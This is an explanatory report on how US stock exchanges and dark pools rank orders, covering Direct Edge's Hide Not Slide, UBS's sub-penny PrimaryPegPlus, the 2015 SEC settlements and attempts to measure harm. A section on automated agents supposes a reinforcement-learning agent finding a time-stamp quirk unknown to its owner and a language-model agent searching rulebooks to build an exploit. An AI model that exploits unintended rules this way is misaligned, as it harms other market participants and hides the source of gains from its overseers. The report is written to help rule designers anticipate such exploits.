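# How automated agents exploit complex market rules, and how rule designers can prepare

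## How exchange rules decide who trades first

An engineered market is a market whose outcomes depend on detailed rules that an operator or regulator wrote and programmed. Examples include stock exchanges, wholesale electricity markets, and the trading systems that run on blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. The rule designer is whoever writes or approves the rules, such as an exchange, a grid operator, a team of software developers, a regulator or a legislature. A rule exploit is a profitable use of a rule, legal or not, that the rule's designers did not intend or that most participants do not understand.

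Exploits matter more where programs do the trading, because a program can repeat a gain of a fraction of a cent all day. The best-documented exploits used the rules by which US stock exchanges decide who trades first when several people want to buy the same stock at the same price. They led to record penalties in 2015 from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates those exchanges.

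### A small order book

For each stock, an exchange keeps a list of the buy and sell orders that are waiting to trade. This list is the order book. Every waiting order has a limit price, the worst price its owner will accept. Suppose that five orders are waiting in one company's shares:

| Order | Side | Shares | Limit price | Time of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Buy | 300 | $10.00 | 9:45:01 |
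| B | Buy | 200 | $10.00 | 9:45:03 |
| C | Buy | 500 | $9.99 | 9:44:50 |
| D | Sell | 400 | $10.01 | 9:45:02 |
| E | Sell | 300 | $10.02 | 9:44:55 |

The highest waiting buy price, $10.00, is the best bid. The lowest waiting sell price, $10.01, is the best offer, and the gap between them is the spread. Suppose someone sends an order to sell 400 shares immediately at whatever price buyers will pay. Nearly all stock exchanges apply price-time priority, which means the best-priced order trades first and, at equal prices, the earliest. So A buys 300 shares at $10.00, B buys the other 100, and B stays in the book with 100 still to buy. C arrived before both of them but gets nothing because it bid a lower price.

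A newcomer who also wants to buy at $10.00 joins the queue behind B. The newcomer can't wait at a slightly higher price, because the smallest price step, or tick, is one cent for US stocks that cost a dollar or more. The next price up is therefore $10.01, and a buy order at that price would trade immediately with D. When the spread is one tick wide, nobody can both wait and offer a better price, so arrival time determines who trades first.

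Traders adapt to whatever behaviour a priority rule rewards. Time priority, which fills the earliest orders at a given price first, compensates traders for the information they give away by posting early. Without it, the survey *Limit Order Books* (2010) points out, traders would do better to wait until the last moment. Some markets instead use a pro-rata rule, which divides each trade among the waiting orders in proportion to their size. If A posts an order for 300 shares and B posts one for 200, a trade of 400 shares would give A 240 and B 160. But B could get the full 200 by posting an order for 300.

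Exchanges also accept hidden orders, which can trade but do not appear in the data that exchanges publish. The SEC's *In the Matter of EDGA Exchange, Inc., and EDGX Exchange, Inc* (2015), an enforcement order against two exchanges that Direct Edge ran, explains that a displayed order trades before a hidden one at the same price. A hidden bid at $10.00 that arrived a minute before A would still trade after B.

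Priority therefore depends on three things the exchange's software records about each order: whether and at what price it displays the order, the price at which it ranks the order (where the order can really trade), and a time stamp. If the owner changes certain terms of the order, the exchange may issue a new time stamp and treat the order as a new arrival. The displayed and ranked prices are the same in the small book above, but they can differ under some order types, which are programmed instructions for how the exchange should price, display, rank and execute an order. Direct Edge's Hide Not Slide, for example, displayed an order at one price and ranked it at a better one.

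### Other exchanges, fees and dark pools

US stocks trade on seventeen exchanges, according to the SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), and each exchange has its own book. The national best bid and offer, or NBBO, is the highest bid and the lowest offer displayed on any of them. Hidden orders do not count towards it. If a second exchange shows a best bid of $9.99 and a best offer of $10.02, the NBBO is $10.00 to $10.01, and both prices come from the book in the table.

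Exchanges compete for orders partly through fees. Under the common "maker-taker" scheme, an exchange charges a fee for an order that trades at once (it "takes" liquidity) and pays a rebate for an order that waited in the book (it "makes" liquidity). EDGX used this scheme, while its sister exchange EDGA paid takers and charged makers for most of 2010 to 2014. Since 2005 the SEC has capped the fee for trading against an exchange's best displayed prices at 0.3 cents a share for stocks at a dollar or more. It adopted a cap of 0.1 cents in 2024, but the SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Exemptive Relief* (2026) postponed that cap to November 2027.

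Fees and rebates of a few tenths of a cent a share matter when the spread is only one cent. Suppose an exchange charges 0.3 cents a share for orders that trade immediately and pays a rebate of 0.2 cents a share for orders that wait in the queue. A firm that buys at $10.00 and sells at $10.01, waiting in the queue both times, earns the one-cent spread plus two rebates, or 1.4 cents a share. If it buys by waiting but then has to sell immediately to another buyer at $10.00, it earns no spread, collects one rebate and pays one fee, losing 0.1 cents a share.

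Much trading happens away from exchanges. A dark pool is a private venue that matches buyers and sellers without displaying their orders. US law classes it as a kind of alternative trading system (ATS). Dealers that trade directly with brokers' customers handle another large part of off-exchange trading. Together, dark pools and these dealers handled 51.9% of the volume in Nasdaq-listed stocks and 47% in stocks listed on the New York Stock Exchange in January 2026, according to the SEC. Hidden trading has also grown on exchanges. On the median exchange, the share of stock volume that traded against hidden orders rose from 16% in early 2015 to about 31% in the second quarter of 2025.

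### What a place in the queue is worth

High-frequency trading firms use fast computers to send and cancel very large numbers of orders, and many make their money by offering to both buy and sell the same stock. One such firm, which the SEC's 2015 order calls Trading Firm A, told Direct Edge that its strategy was to capture spreads and collect rebates. To do this, it had to be nearly certain that it could enter and exit each trade at the prices it intended, and it relied partly on queue position for that certainty.

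Moallemi and Yuan (2016), in *A Model for Queue Position Valuation in a Limit Order Book*, put a price on the advantage. For an order to sell at the best offer, they write the value per share as

V = α × (δ − AS).

Here α is the probability that the order trades before its owner cancels it, and δ is the amount by which the order's price exceeds the current best estimate of the share's value. AS, which stands for adverse selection, is the expected rise in that estimate by the time of the trade, given that the trade happens. This rise is a cost to the seller, who has sold too cheaply.

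A place near the front of the queue improves both α and AS. The order trades sooner, so the price has less time to move away. It also trades with a better mix of counterparties. A sell order at the front trades with the next buyer, however small, while one at the back of a long queue trades only when somebody buys a lot at once, and people who do that often know something the seller doesn't.

Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that δ is half a cent. At the front of the queue, a fill probability of 0.8 and an adverse selection cost of 0.2 cents give an order a value of 0.24 cents a share. At the back, a fill probability of 0.4 and an adverse selection cost of 0.6 cents give the same order a value of minus 0.04 cents a share. *Queuing Uncertainty of Limit Orders*, another modelling paper, also finds that an identical order can make money when it is first in the queue and lose money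 when it is last. A rebate of 0.2 cents a share would make the order at the back slightly profitable, which helps explain why long queues form.

Moallemi and Yuan fitted their model to Nasdaq data and checked it against simulated trading on past records. For some stocks whose tick is large relative to their price, the value of queue position was of the same order of magnitude as the spread. When the tick is relatively small, traders can gain priority by offering a slightly better price, so queue position matters less.

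For *To Make, or to Take, That Is the Question* (2025), Albers, Cucuringu and colleagues sent 232,897 live orders of the minimum size to the cryptocurrency exchange Binance over one week. They didn't try to predict the price, and they cancelled an order only when the price had moved away from it. When the queues on both sides were equal, about half of the orders traded. The orders that traded tended to be ones their owner would regret, because a waiting buy order always trades if the price falls through it but is left behind if the price rises first. Orders with poor queue positions traded less often, and their trades were worse. Bitcoin contracts on Binance differ from US stocks, including in their fees, but they trade through the same price-time queue, with a spread that is almost always one tick wide. Albers and colleagues also note that being first in a new queue after the price changes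 requires very high speed, special order types, or both.

Total profits were modest by Wall Street standards. McNamara (2016), in *The Law and Ethics of High-Frequency Trading*, cites estimates that all US high-frequency trading firms made $7.2 billion in 2009 and $1.3 billion in 2014. Nobody has separated out the part that came from queue position. But the gains could be very steady. Virtu Financial, a large firm, disclosed only one day of trading losses in five years.

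### Three rules from 2005

In 2005 the SEC adopted Regulation NMS (for "national market system"), a set of rules meant to make competing exchanges work as one market. Three of them shaped the order types of the following decade.

Rule 611 requires venues to have procedures to prevent "trade-throughs", which are trades at a price worse than the best price that another exchange displays and will honour automatically. While order D offers shares at $10.01, the second exchange may not fill a buyer at $10.02. The SEC wanted investors to get the best available price, and it wanted to reward people for displaying orders, because public prices consist of displayed orders. The rule protects only each exchange's best price, has nine exceptions, and creates no queue across venues, so a dark pool may fill a seller at $10.00 while A and B are still waiting on the exchange. One exception, which matters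 for later cases, lets a trader use an "intermarket sweep order" to trade immediately at a worse price if the trader simultaneously sends orders to take every better protected price elsewhere.

The ban on locked markets is in Rule 610(e), which was Rule 610(d) at the time of the 2015 cases. A market is locked when the best bid equals the best offer, and crossed when the bid is higher. Suppose an order to buy at $10.01 reaches the second exchange, where the lowest offer is $10.02. The order cannot trade there, and displaying it would lock the market because D is offering to sell at $10.01 on the first exchange. Exchanges must require their members to reasonably avoid displaying quotations that lock or cross the market. Locked markets had become frequent before 2005, and the SEC partly blamed fees and rebates, because buyers who could have traded with a seller like D preferred to post matching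 bids elsewhere and wait for rebates. The ban was meant to send those buyers to the seller, reward whoever displayed a price first, and give investors a clear picture of supply and demand.

Rule 612 forbids exchanges and brokers to display, rank or accept orders in steps smaller than one cent for stocks priced at a dollar or more. It was meant to stop traders from overtaking a waiting order by a meaningless amount. If bids of $10.0001 were legal, a newcomer could overtake A's 300 shares for three cents in total, and people like A would stop posting orders. The rule governs orders rather than trades, so two parties can still trade at the midpoint of the NBBO, here $10.005. In 2024 the SEC adopted a half-cent tick for stocks whose average spread is 1.5 cents or less. The SEC estimated that this would cover almost 1,800 stocks and about 66% of share volume, according to *Reg NMS resized*, a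 summary by the law firm Davis Polk. The SEC has postponed this change to November 2027 as well.

Each rule addressed a real problem, but together they made being first more valuable. Rule 612 stops traders from getting ahead of a queue by bidding a tiny amount more. The second exchange has an order to buy at $10.01 that it can't execute, and the ban on locked markets stops it from displaying the order at that price. It can cancel the order, send it to the first exchange, or display it at $10.00 and raise it later. If it keeps the order, the price and time stamp it chooses for ranking determine who is first in line at $10.01 once D's offer disappears. In June 2026, the SEC proposed repealing Rules 611 and 610(e). It now says that exchanges developed many of their order types in response to these and related requirements.

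### Exploits, breaches, manipulation and faults

People often confuse four different things when they call a market rigged. An invented example helps to separate them. Suppose an exchange lets an order keep its time stamp when its owner makes it larger. A trader could then place 1-share orders early at many prices, wait until one reaches the front of the queue, and increase it to 5,000 shares.

If the rulebook allows this and its drafters never thought of such a use, the trader has found a rule exploit. Everyone has followed the rules, so the remedy is to change them. Before 2005, for example, traders locked markets in response to a fee schedule. The SEC regarded this as harmful and wrote a new rule.

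If the rulebook instead promises a new time stamp but the exchange's system works differently, the exchange is breaking its own rule. In one such case, described in the SEC's 2015 order, the rulebooks of EDGA and EDGX contained a single procedure for orders that would lock the market, but the exchanges operated three. US law requires an exchange to file its rules with the SEC and follow them, and the SEC found that both exchanges had failed to do so. They settled without admitting or denying the findings. A customer did not violate these requirements merely by using the undescribed order type.

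Market manipulation involves deceiving other traders or pushing the price artificially. Our trader would be manipulating the market if they enlarged the order only to give a false impression of demand, planning to cancel it before anyone could trade. This is called spoofing, or layering when it involves several orders at different prices. McNamara treats both as fast versions of old frauds. He discusses queue-jumping order types separately because the exchange itself lets customers who use them move ahead of others. He still considers those order types unfair, even when no one has been deceived by a fake order.

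A software fault occurs when a program does not do what its programmers intended. They may have intended it to issue a new time stamp, for example, and made a mistake. The repair is technical, but a fault can also have legal consequences. After two systems incidents at Direct Edge in 2010 and 2011, the SEC found that its exchanges had responded to one of them by taking over members' positions and trading out of them, which their own rules did not allow. The categories can also overlap when a trader discovers the time-stamp mistake and profits from it. The trader is exploiting the rule as programmed, while the exchange has a fault to repair and may be in breach of its rulebook.

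### Three kinds of automated agent

An automated agent is any program that chooses its own actions in a market. How it chooses affects which exploits it can find, as the hypothetical time-stamp rule shows.

A hand-coded agent follows explicit instructions written by a person, such as when to join the queue and when to cancel an order. It can use an exploit very quickly, but a person has to learn about the exploit first, by studying the rules, experimenting with orders or hearing about it from the exchange.

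A learning agent finds its strategy by trial and error, usually through reinforcement learning. In this method, the program takes an action, receives a numerical reward such as profit, and adjusts itself to make rewarded actions more likely. Over many thousands of attempts, it might happen to enlarge an old order, trade sooner than usual, and gradually make a habit of enlarging old orders. It can learn this without a description of the rule, but it has to practise in a live market or in a simulator that reproduces the quirk. Its owner may see the profits without knowing where they come from.

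A language-model agent is built on a large language model, a neural network trained on huge quantities of text. It can read documents and code, plan, and act through software tools. Before sending any orders, it could search the exchange's rulebook and technical specifications for what happens to the time stamp of an enlarged order, identify the opportunity, and write a program to use it. It can also set up and train a learning agent, so the three kinds of agent overlap in practice. However, rulebooks as inaccurate as those of EDGA and EDGX would mislead it until it tested its conclusions with real orders.

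## How complex order types moved some traders ahead in the queue

Price sliding is one way to handle an order that would lock the market. The exchange displays the order one step away from its limit price and moves it back when the market allows. Direct Edge offered several versions, which differed in the price at which the exchange ranked the waiting order and in whether the order got a new time stamp when it moved back.

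### Two bids at $8.00

In the SEC's example from its 2015 order against EDGA and EDGX, the best bid in the national market is $7.99 and the best offer, on another exchange, is $8.00. Two traders each send EDGA a bid at $8.00. Both orders are non-routable, which means EDGA may not forward them to the other exchange. The first trader uses an instruction called Price Adjust, and the second, who arrives five seconds later, uses one called Hide Not Slide.

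| Time | Event | Price Adjust bid | Hide Not Slide bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | First bid arrives | Displayed at $7.99, ranked at $7.99, stamp 10:00:00 | Not yet sent |
| 10:00:05 | Second bid arrives | No change | Displayed at $7.99, ranked at $8.00, stamp 10:00:05 |
| 10:00:09 | Last $8.00 offer disappears, best offer becomes $8.01 | Displayed at $8.00, ranked at $8.00, stamp 10:00:09 | Displayed at $8.00, ranked at $8.00, stamp 10:00:05 |

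Both bids now stand at $8.00, but the Hide Not Slide bid is first in line even though it arrived later, so it will trade with the next person to sell at that price. EDGA gave the Price Adjust bid a new time stamp when it moved back to $8.00. The exchange's software had treated the Hide Not Slide bid as being at $8.00 all along, so that bid kept its original time stamp.

The Hide Not Slide bid also had an advantage before the offer disappeared. Suppose that at 10:00:07 someone sends EDGA an order to sell at $7.99 or better. EDGA fills the Hide Not Slide bid first because it ranks that bid at $8.00 and the Price Adjust bid at $7.99. But the Hide Not Slide buyer pays $8.00 a share, while the Price Adjust buyer would have paid $7.99.

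Direct Edge had a third instruction, Single Re-Price, which moved the order to $7.99 once and left it there. If the offer then disappeared, a trader who still wanted to pay $8.00 would have had to send a new order.

None of the three procedures matched the only one described in the exchanges' filed rules. Under those rules, an order that would lock or cross the market kept its rank at the locking price, $8.00 in this example, and received a new time stamp when the exchange displayed it there. The rules therefore combined the ranking of Hide Not Slide with the time stamp of Price Adjust. A careful reader would have concluded that no order could keep its old time stamp through a slide, but on EDGA some orders could.

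### How EDGX differed

EDGX used the name Hide Not Slide for a more complicated order. It had introduced Midpoint Match, a hidden order that can trade only at the midpoint of the NBBO. To accommodate these orders, EDGX ranked a Hide Not Slide bid at the midpoint too. In the example, the exchange displayed the bid at $7.99 and ranked it at $7.995, with discretion to pay up to $8.00.

At $7.995, the Hide Not Slide bid traded ahead of every hidden order eligible to trade at the midpoint, including orders that had arrived earlier. When the $8.00 offer disappeared, EDGX gave the bid a new time stamp but still placed it ahead of all other orders at $8.00, including bids that had slid earlier under other instructions.

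This priority had one exception, the day intermarket sweep order, which stays in the book if it doesn't trade at once. Suppose the $8.00 offer is for 200 shares. A fast trader sends an order to buy them and, at the same moment, a day sweep order to EDGX bidding $8.00 for 1,000 more. Because the trader is removing the offer, EDGX can display the new bid at $8.00 immediately. The Hide Not Slide bid also appears at $8.00, but behind the new bid. On EDGA, a Hide Not Slide bid that became displayable because of an incoming sweep order lost its old time stamp. So a Hide Not Slide user could still lose the front of the queue to a trader quick enough to take the last offer.

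Another exception applied to post-only orders, which normally may not trade with an order already in the book because their owners want to wait and collect a rebate. On EDGX, a post-only Hide Not Slide order could trade immediately and pay a fee if the better price saved more than the rebate it gave up. A buyer who pays $7.995 instead of $8.00 saves half a cent a share, more than a rebate of two or three tenths of a cent. EDGX's filed rules stated that a post-only order would not trade with orders in the book unless its owner had instructed otherwise.

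Direct Edge also had to correct a flaw in how the post-only instruction worked with the discretion to pay $8.00. Suppose the seller at $8.00 is on EDGX itself. A post-only Hide Not Slide bid at $8.00 arrives. It can't trade with the waiting seller, so it goes into the book. A second seller then arrives at $8.00, and the bid trades with that one. The second seller has traded ahead of the first at the same price, which violates price-time priority. Each instruction made sense separately, and the fault appeared only when orders arrived in this sequence. After members complained, Direct Edge changed the logic on September 2, 2010, so that the bid could not use its discretion while anyone on EDGX was displaying an offer at $8.00.

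### What a customer asked for, and who was told

Hide Not Slide began with a customer's request in late 2008, when the high-frequency firm Trading Firm A complained to Direct Edge about its existing price sliding, which worked like Price Adjust. The firm's bids slid to a lower price than it was willing to pay, then returned with new time stamps that put them behind orders that had arrived later. Sometimes a returning bid traded as a taker, and the firm paid a fee instead of collecting the rebate it had planned on.

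The firm asked for an order that could "hide" at its original price and "light up" when the market allowed, while keeping its time stamp. It said that other trading venues already had something similar. It also told Direct Edge that with the new order type it would probably send 12–15 million orders a day, up from 4–5 million. More orders meant more volume and revenue for Direct Edge. Direct Edge agreed to the request, partly because it thought similar firms would benefit too.

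Direct Edge was competing hard for this business. The TRADE, a trade magazine, reported that alongside the launch it planned a June promotion giving every customer who added orders to EDGX a rebate of 0.3 cents a share. Customers normally had to reach large daily volumes to earn that rebate, such as 40 million shares added across the two platforms. The fee for trading against those orders would stay at 0.28 cents a share, so the platform would have paid out slightly more than it took in on each such trade.

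Customer requests for unusual order types were common across the industry. Dolgopolov (2014), in *High-Frequency Trading, Order Types, and the Evolution of the Securities Market Structure*, quotes an anonymous employee of Archipelago, a trading venue that later became NYSE Arca, who recalled that customers, typically high-frequency firms, had asked for many of these order types.

High-frequency firms also shaped the EDGX version. In May 2009 Direct Edge asked Trading Firm A and another high-frequency firm, Trading Firm B, what they thought of its plans for midpoint trading, under which Midpoint Match orders would trade ahead of Hide Not Slide orders. Both firms objected that their Hide Not Slide orders were displayed and had more aggressive limit prices, and Direct Edge reversed the priority. The post-only exception came from Trading Firm B. The exception also benefited Direct Edge, which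 could charge both sides of a midpoint trade a fee instead of charging one and paying the other.

Direct Edge publicly described the basic order type in technical specifications that it put on its website in April 2009. On May 27 it emailed all subscribers to explain that Hide Not Slide orders kept their priority and that other slid orders would "lose priority" because of a new time stamp. The trade publication The TRADE also explained this difference, using an example with a bid of 10 cents and an offer of 11 cents.

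Direct Edge did not notify all members of the later changes, which were the midpoint ranking, the priority over midpoint orders and the post-only exception. It explained them to Trading Firms A and B, to a third high-frequency firm in June 2010, and to some others who asked. The technical specifications for EDGX still described the order as ranked at the locking price, and those for EDGA did not mention that the order usually kept its time stamp when the exchange displayed it. Direct Edge did not file rules describing the order types until the summer of 2014. The EDGX filing, which the SEC published that July, replaced two short descriptions of price sliding with seven named instructions, three of them for short sales.

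The default setting mattered too, because it decided what happened to customers who had given no instruction at all.

| Period | Default on EDGA | Default on EDGX |
|---|---|---|
| May 2009 to July 2010 | Price Adjust | Price Adjust |
| July to October 2010 | Hide Not Slide | Hide Not Slide |
| October to November 2010 | Price Adjust | Price Adjust |
| From November 2010 | Hide Not Slide | Price Adjust |

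Direct Edge recorded these changes in its public specifications, but staff also reminded key high-frequency firms, including Trading Firms A and B, to mark their orders. Before the October 2010 change, staff had noted internally that these firms were getting Hide Not Slide by default, and that Direct Edge could lose substantial revenue if the firms did not start marking their orders. A member who got no reminder and didn't read the specifications would have lost the better queue position on EDGX by leaving its orders unchanged.

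### How Haim Bodek found out

Haim Bodek was one of the traders these order types put at a disadvantage, even though he ran a high-frequency firm himself. He had traded at Goldman Sachs and UBS before founding the firm, Trading Machines, in 2007. According to the podcast Chat With Traders, at its peak the firm had 25 people and accounted for 0.5% of all options trading volume. It also traded stocks, and in 2009 that business deteriorated on several venues, including Direct Edge.

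Naked Capitalism's *The Wall Street Code* (2013) reproduces much of the Wall Street Journal article that made Bodek's story public. By Bodek's account, his firm's profits fell by more than $10,000 a day. He suspected a bug in his code and asked several trading venues about it. On December 2, 2009, at Direct Edge's holiday party, the company's sales director told him that his code had no bug and that he was using the wrong order type. Bodek had been sending ordinary limit orders, and the sales director suggested Hide Not Slide instead. Bodek says the sales director told him that Direct Edge had created it to attract high-frequency firms.

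A few days later Bodek emailed the sales director, "Man I feel like an idiot." He wrote that he had not understood how badly an ordinary limit order performed. He then learned that other exchanges had their own variations of these order types. Bodek eventually closed Trading Machines, and in the summer of 2011 he filed a whistleblower complaint with the SEC, according to a 2014 Wall Street Journal piece, *How One Whistleblower Turned the Tables on High-Frequency Traders*. His law firm, Hagens Berman, says the complaint prompted the case against Direct Edge, which ended in a record penalty.

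The dates only partly fit his explanation. Price Adjust was the default on both Direct Edge platforms throughout the second half of 2009, so a firm sending plain, non-routable limit orders would have lost its place as in the $8.00 example. But Chat With Traders dates the firm's losses from the beginning of 2009, and the SEC found that Direct Edge began rolling out Hide Not Slide in May. If the losses did start that early, something else caused the first ones, perhaps similar order types at other venues.

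Bodek argued more broadly, in a passage that Dolgopolov quotes, that even a very sophisticated user would not have learned from manuals and regulatory filings how the top firms used special order types. He thought the most important details were the intended uses, the expected sequences of orders and the rules of precedence. His claim is too strong for Hide Not Slide in 2009, because an email to every subscriber had explained the effect on priority. It is fair for EDGX from 2010, where the specifications gave the wrong ranking price. A firm could still have tested its orders against the live exchange, but only if it had some reason to doubt the manual.

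### A bid of $50.002

The Swiss bank UBS ran a dark pool that was the biggest in the United States for stocks by dollar volume in the second quarter of 2014, with trades worth more than $416 billion. Like an exchange, the pool generally followed price-time priority. In June 2010 UBS launched an order type called PrimaryPegPlus, which let a trader get ahead by bidding a fraction of a cent more, with no change to time stamps.

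The SEC's *In the Matter of UBS Securities LLC* (2015) explains how it worked. A pegged order has no fixed price and follows the NBBO up and down. PrimaryPegPlus added or subtracted a percentage of the spread, chosen by the trader. For a buy order, with p as that percentage,

price = best bid + p × (best offer − best bid).

UBS's user manual gave an example of an order priced at the best bid plus 10% of the spread. With a best bid of $50.00 and a best offer of $50.02, 10% of the two-cent spread is 0.2 cents, so the order bids $50.002. It trades before every buy order at $50.00, however long those have waited.

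| Percentage of the spread | Bid | Extra cost of buying 1,000 shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50.0002 | $0.20 |
| 10% | $50.002 | $2.00 |
| 50% | $50.01 | $10.00 |

In this example, only the 50% bid falls on a whole cent. The others break Rule 612's ban on orders priced in fractions of a cent. UBS had told the SEC in its filings that it accepted only whole-cent prices. Other venues rejected fractional-cent bids, so UBS gained an unfair advantage over its competitors.

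UBS at first let traders use as little as 1% of the spread. Its staff came to think this was too small, and on August 3, 2010 it raised the minimum to 10%. One high-frequency firm then stopped using the order type, which suggests that it had been getting its place in the queue for almost nothing and did not think that place was worth ten times as much.

Fractions of a cent also got into the UBS pool in ways other than PrimaryPegPlus. An older order type let traders bid or offer one cent away from the midpoint. When the best prices were $30.00 and $30.03, the midpoint was $30.015, so these orders were priced at $30.005 and $30.025. Technical problems produced tens of millions more sub-penny orders, most of them because of a coding error. UBS's router, which sends customers' orders to different venues, calculated the midpoint and wrote it on the order as a fixed price. Rule 612 allows an order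 pegged to the midpoint even when the midpoint includes half a cent, but it does not allow an order with that same price written on it. A designer who tested only trade prices would have missed the difference.

UBS also told only some subscribers about PrimaryPegPlus. Its staff began pitching the order type more than three months before the launch, almost entirely to market makers (firms that continuously offer to buy and sell) and high-frequency traders. When an employee suggested telling all clients, the head of the pool preferred not to push it too hard until two high-frequency firms had tried it. In another case, an employee deleted the relevant instructions from a message to a potential subscriber, partly because of an earlier business dispute. About eight of the roughly 35 subscribers at the launch never received notice. UBS withdrew the order type in March 2011, after SEC examiners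 questioned whether it was legal.

That same month, UBS had also sent one high-frequency firm a spreadsheet that marked, for each of thousands of the firm's trades on two days, whether a retail broker had sent the order on the other side. Subscribers could not readily get that information elsewhere. The UBS employee who proposed sending it understood that the firm would use it to steer its PrimaryPegPlus orders towards retail orders.

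### An undisclosed block on high-frequency traders

The UBS pool also had a hidden feature that worked against high-frequency firms. From March 2010, orders from clients who paid to use UBS's own trading algorithms could be blocked from trading with subscribers UBS had labelled "non-natural". UBS called this the natural-only crossing restriction. Most or all of these subscribers were market makers and high-frequency traders.

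UBS first drew up the list by judgement. It later used a score based on how prices moved in the second after each subscriber's trades, which indicates how much adverse selection the other side suffered. UBS wanted to protect its algorithm clients from that cost. Those clients typically paid more per share than direct subscribers.

The restriction could change who traded first. Suppose a high-frequency firm is first in line to sell at $50.00 and a pension fund's broker is second. A UBS algorithm with the restriction switched on then sends an order to buy at $50.00. The order skips the high-frequency firm and trades with the broker. Until November 2011, the manual stated that orders had priority by price and then by time of receipt, and did not mention this exception.

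No other subscriber could use the restriction, and many didn't know it existed. Some firms on the list didn't know the pool had closed them off from millions of orders. In September 2010, one UBS employee proposed telling a high-frequency subscriber that it was on the list. A colleague refused, saying this "raises too many questions". UBS later sent this same subscriber the spreadsheet, giving it special help with one feature while another worked against it. UBS didn't describe the restriction to all subscribers until July 2012.

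### The case for these order types

Price sliding addresses a real problem. The law discourages exchanges from displaying a locking bid, and forwarding the bid to another exchange can be expensive. In *Who Uses Which Order Type and Why?*, Li, Ye and Zheng give an example from the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) in 2010–11. A trader who hoped to wait there and collect a rebate of 0.13 cents a share would instead pay a fee of 0.30 cents if the exchange forwarded the order to a matching price elsewhere. The difference of 0.43 cents is a large part of a one-cent spread. More than half of the orders in their sample that did not trade on arrival carried an instruction to cancel rather than forward them. Sliding the order is a reasonable alternative for market makers, who earn their income from spreads and rebates.

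Hide Not Slide arguably also respected time priority better than Price Adjust did. Its user had offered to pay $8.00 at 10:00:05 and stayed willing to pay it. If both traders in the example had used Hide Not Slide, the one who came first would have stayed first. The outcome was unfair because the exchange treated two identical bids differently and many traders didn't know they had a choice.

Fast traders who have no way to hold a place in the queue can keep sending the same order until one arrives at the right moment. Under Price Adjust, this can work, because a new bid that arrives just as the offer disappears may get ahead of one that has been waiting at $7.99. BATS, a competitor that later merged with Direct Edge, advertised its own version of sliding as a way to avoid these retries. In a customer document that Dolgopolov cites, it promised that traders would no longer need to retry orders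 "multiple times in rapid succession".

A good reply to this defence is that the ban on locked markets was supposed to send the $8.00 buyer to the seller who was already displaying $8.00. Hide Not Slide let the buyer wait for a rebate and hold a place at $8.00 without showing the public that anyone would pay that much. It complied with the ban on displaying such a bid but partly defeated the ban's purpose. Joseph Mecane, an NYSE executive, drew a different lesson in testimony to the US Senate in 2012. He argued that market structure creates the demand for complicated order types, so anyone who wants fewer of them should simplify the structure first.

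There are arguments for the features at UBS too. A seller who met a PrimaryPegPlus bid received $50.002 instead of $50.00, so the people who lost were the other buyers in the queue. The restriction on high-frequency traders protected large investors from a well-documented cost. But neither argument explains why UBS did not tell some subscribers about the features, and the first is an argument against Rule 612 itself, which exists to protect those other buyers.

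EDGX continued to offer sliding with a hidden price after the scandal. It retired Single Re-Price on November 3, 2014, according to a Direct Edge notice. In July 2015 it replaced Hide Not Slide with "Display-Price Sliding" and kept Price Adjust as a separate choice, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; EDGX Exchange, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2015). The same notice shows that the new option was modelled on the version at BATS's main exchange. EDGX said it made the change so that the merged company's systems would be consistent and less complex.

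### What other traders lost

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much Hide Not Slide or PrimaryPegPlus cost other traders. The $10,000 a day that Bodek reported is the whole fall in one firm's profits, whatever the cause. Two larger pieces of evidence come closer to such a measurement, though neither isolates these order types.

Li and colleagues studied 152 million transaction records for 109 NYSE stocks from January 2010 to March 2011. Plain market and limit orders made up less than a tenth of the volume, and both lost money on average. Measured 30 seconds after the trade, limit orders that refused forwarding earned 1.02 basis points (hundredths of a percent) more than those that accepted it, or about half a cent on a $50 share. The researchers attribute 0.76 basis points of the difference to better places in the queue and the rest to faster cancelling when prices moved.

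This shows that users of the more specialised orders won races for the front of the queue, and roughly what winning was worth, but not that the orders caused the gain. The data did not identify traders, and fast firms are more likely to choose such orders. These orders are also related to Hide Not Slide but not identical to it, because they cancel instead of sliding.

The other estimate comes from a lawsuit that the city of Providence and other investors brought against several exchanges. Their expert, the former high-frequency trader David Lauer, put the damage to slower firms at nearly $480,000 a day in a sample of 100 stocks. For trades in which a fast firm took a slower firm's waiting order, he compared the trade price with the price one second later. He then did the same for trades between two slower firms, and treated the difference between the two results as the harm.

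In March 2022, Judge Furman excluded Lauer's estimate in *City of Providence v. BATS Global Markets*. Lauer had sorted firms into fast and slow without checking which of them used the exchanges' special order types, data feeds or server space. Some of the supposedly slow brokers apparently used the same products. He also had no way to separate the effect of those products from the effect of advantages that fast firms had built themselves.

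Measuring the harm from queue-jumping poses a further difficulty, though the ruling did not depend on it. Lauer measured what happened when fast firms traded against orders already in the book, but Hide Not Slide mostly helped orders that were themselves waiting in the book. It harmed the traders behind them, who traded later or not at all, and a missed trade has no price to compare. To measure that loss, a researcher would need the exchange's own record of each order's instruction and rank, and would have to work out who would have traded under a single sliding rule.

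Furman dismissed the claims because the investors had not shown an injury they could trace to the products, but he did not find the products harmless. The investors appealed and then withdrew their appeals, according to a later ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York.

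## What regulators punished and what they left alone

In January 2015 the SEC settled with EDGA and EDGX, and three days later with UBS. None of the three admitted or denied the findings. Most of the charges were that a venue had handled orders differently from how it had described this to the SEC and its customers. Getting ahead in the queue was itself an offence only where a venue allowed it through prices in fractions of a cent.

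### The charges against EDGA and EDGX

The SEC relied on two sections of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Section 19(b)(1) requires an exchange to file every new or changed rule with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The rule generally cannot take effect until the SEC approves it. A rule includes any material aspect of how the exchange operates, unless an existing rule already reasonably implies it. The price at which EDGX ranked a Hide Not Slide order was therefore a rule, even though Direct Edge had never filed it. Section 19(g)(1) requires an exchange to follow its own rules. EDGA and EDGX broke Section 19(b)(1) by not filing accurate descriptions of their three sliding instructions, and Section 19(g)(1) by handling orders in ways that their filed rules did not allow.

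Direct Edge had described much of this in its technical specifications, but the SEC held that even accurate specifications are no substitute for filed rules. A filing lets the public object to a proposed rule and the SEC reject it, whereas members read specifications after the exchange has decided.

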